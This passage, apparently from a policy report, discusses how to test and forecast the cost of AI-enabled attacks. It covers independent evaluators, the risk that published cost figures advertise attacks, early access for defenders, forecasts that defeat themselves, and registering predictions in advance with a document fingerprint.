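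Independent testers could make this harder by choosing the agents themselves, keeping some tasks secret and reporting the cheapest method that works. Goldstein and Sastry warn that outside testers who sign nondisclosure agreements may not be able to speak freely, and suggest that a third party such as a government institute could oversee the work. The external review in Anthropic's policy is a partial model. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company receive a nearly complete risk report and publish their assessment, including whether the company was right to withhold information. But the policy requires the review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

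Publishing costs could also help criminals. A figure showing that an attack costs less than it earns effectively advertises the attack, especially if published with the name of the model and the stage that became cheaper. Publishers could give the public a broad range, such as "between $10 and $100", and share the details with software companies, banks and other potential victims, but then fewer people could find mistakes. The SaferAI team publishes its numbers so that other experts can identify where they disagree.

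Giving defenders the details first would help only if they had time to use them. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median respondents thought that giving trusted defenders a powerful model four months before its open release would reduce the risk from worms, though several doubted that four months was enough. Small organisations that take months to install updates would gain little from a private warning about costs.

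A forecast of harm can turn out wrong because people act on it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which AI may give defenders a temporary advantage. Suppose a forecaster predicts that damage will rise from $50 million to $500 million, banks respond by delaying suspicious payments, and damage stays at $50 million. The forecast would look like a false alarm, even though the banks' response to it may have prevented the increase. The four-factor estimates do not include such responses, because the SaferAI team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

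Forecasters can deal with part of this problem by making two predictions, one if defences stay the same and one if specified defences improve. If some banks introduce the payment delay six months before others, comparing the two groups would show roughly how much the delay helped, provided that criminals did not move to the unprotected banks.

Registering forecasts in advance would also stop people from choosing a convenient value of *e* afterwards. Each entry should name the attack, the cost estimate, the period, and the data that will be used to check it. Predictions about the number of attempts are easier to check than predictions about total damage, because one enormous loss cannot distort them. In the example above, suppose the count of attempts could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A count of 16,000 would then fit only the weak response, while 180,000 would fit both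 the proportional and strong responses.

A forecaster can register a forecast without revealing it immediately by publishing a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. The forecaster can then release the document itself once defenders have had time to act.
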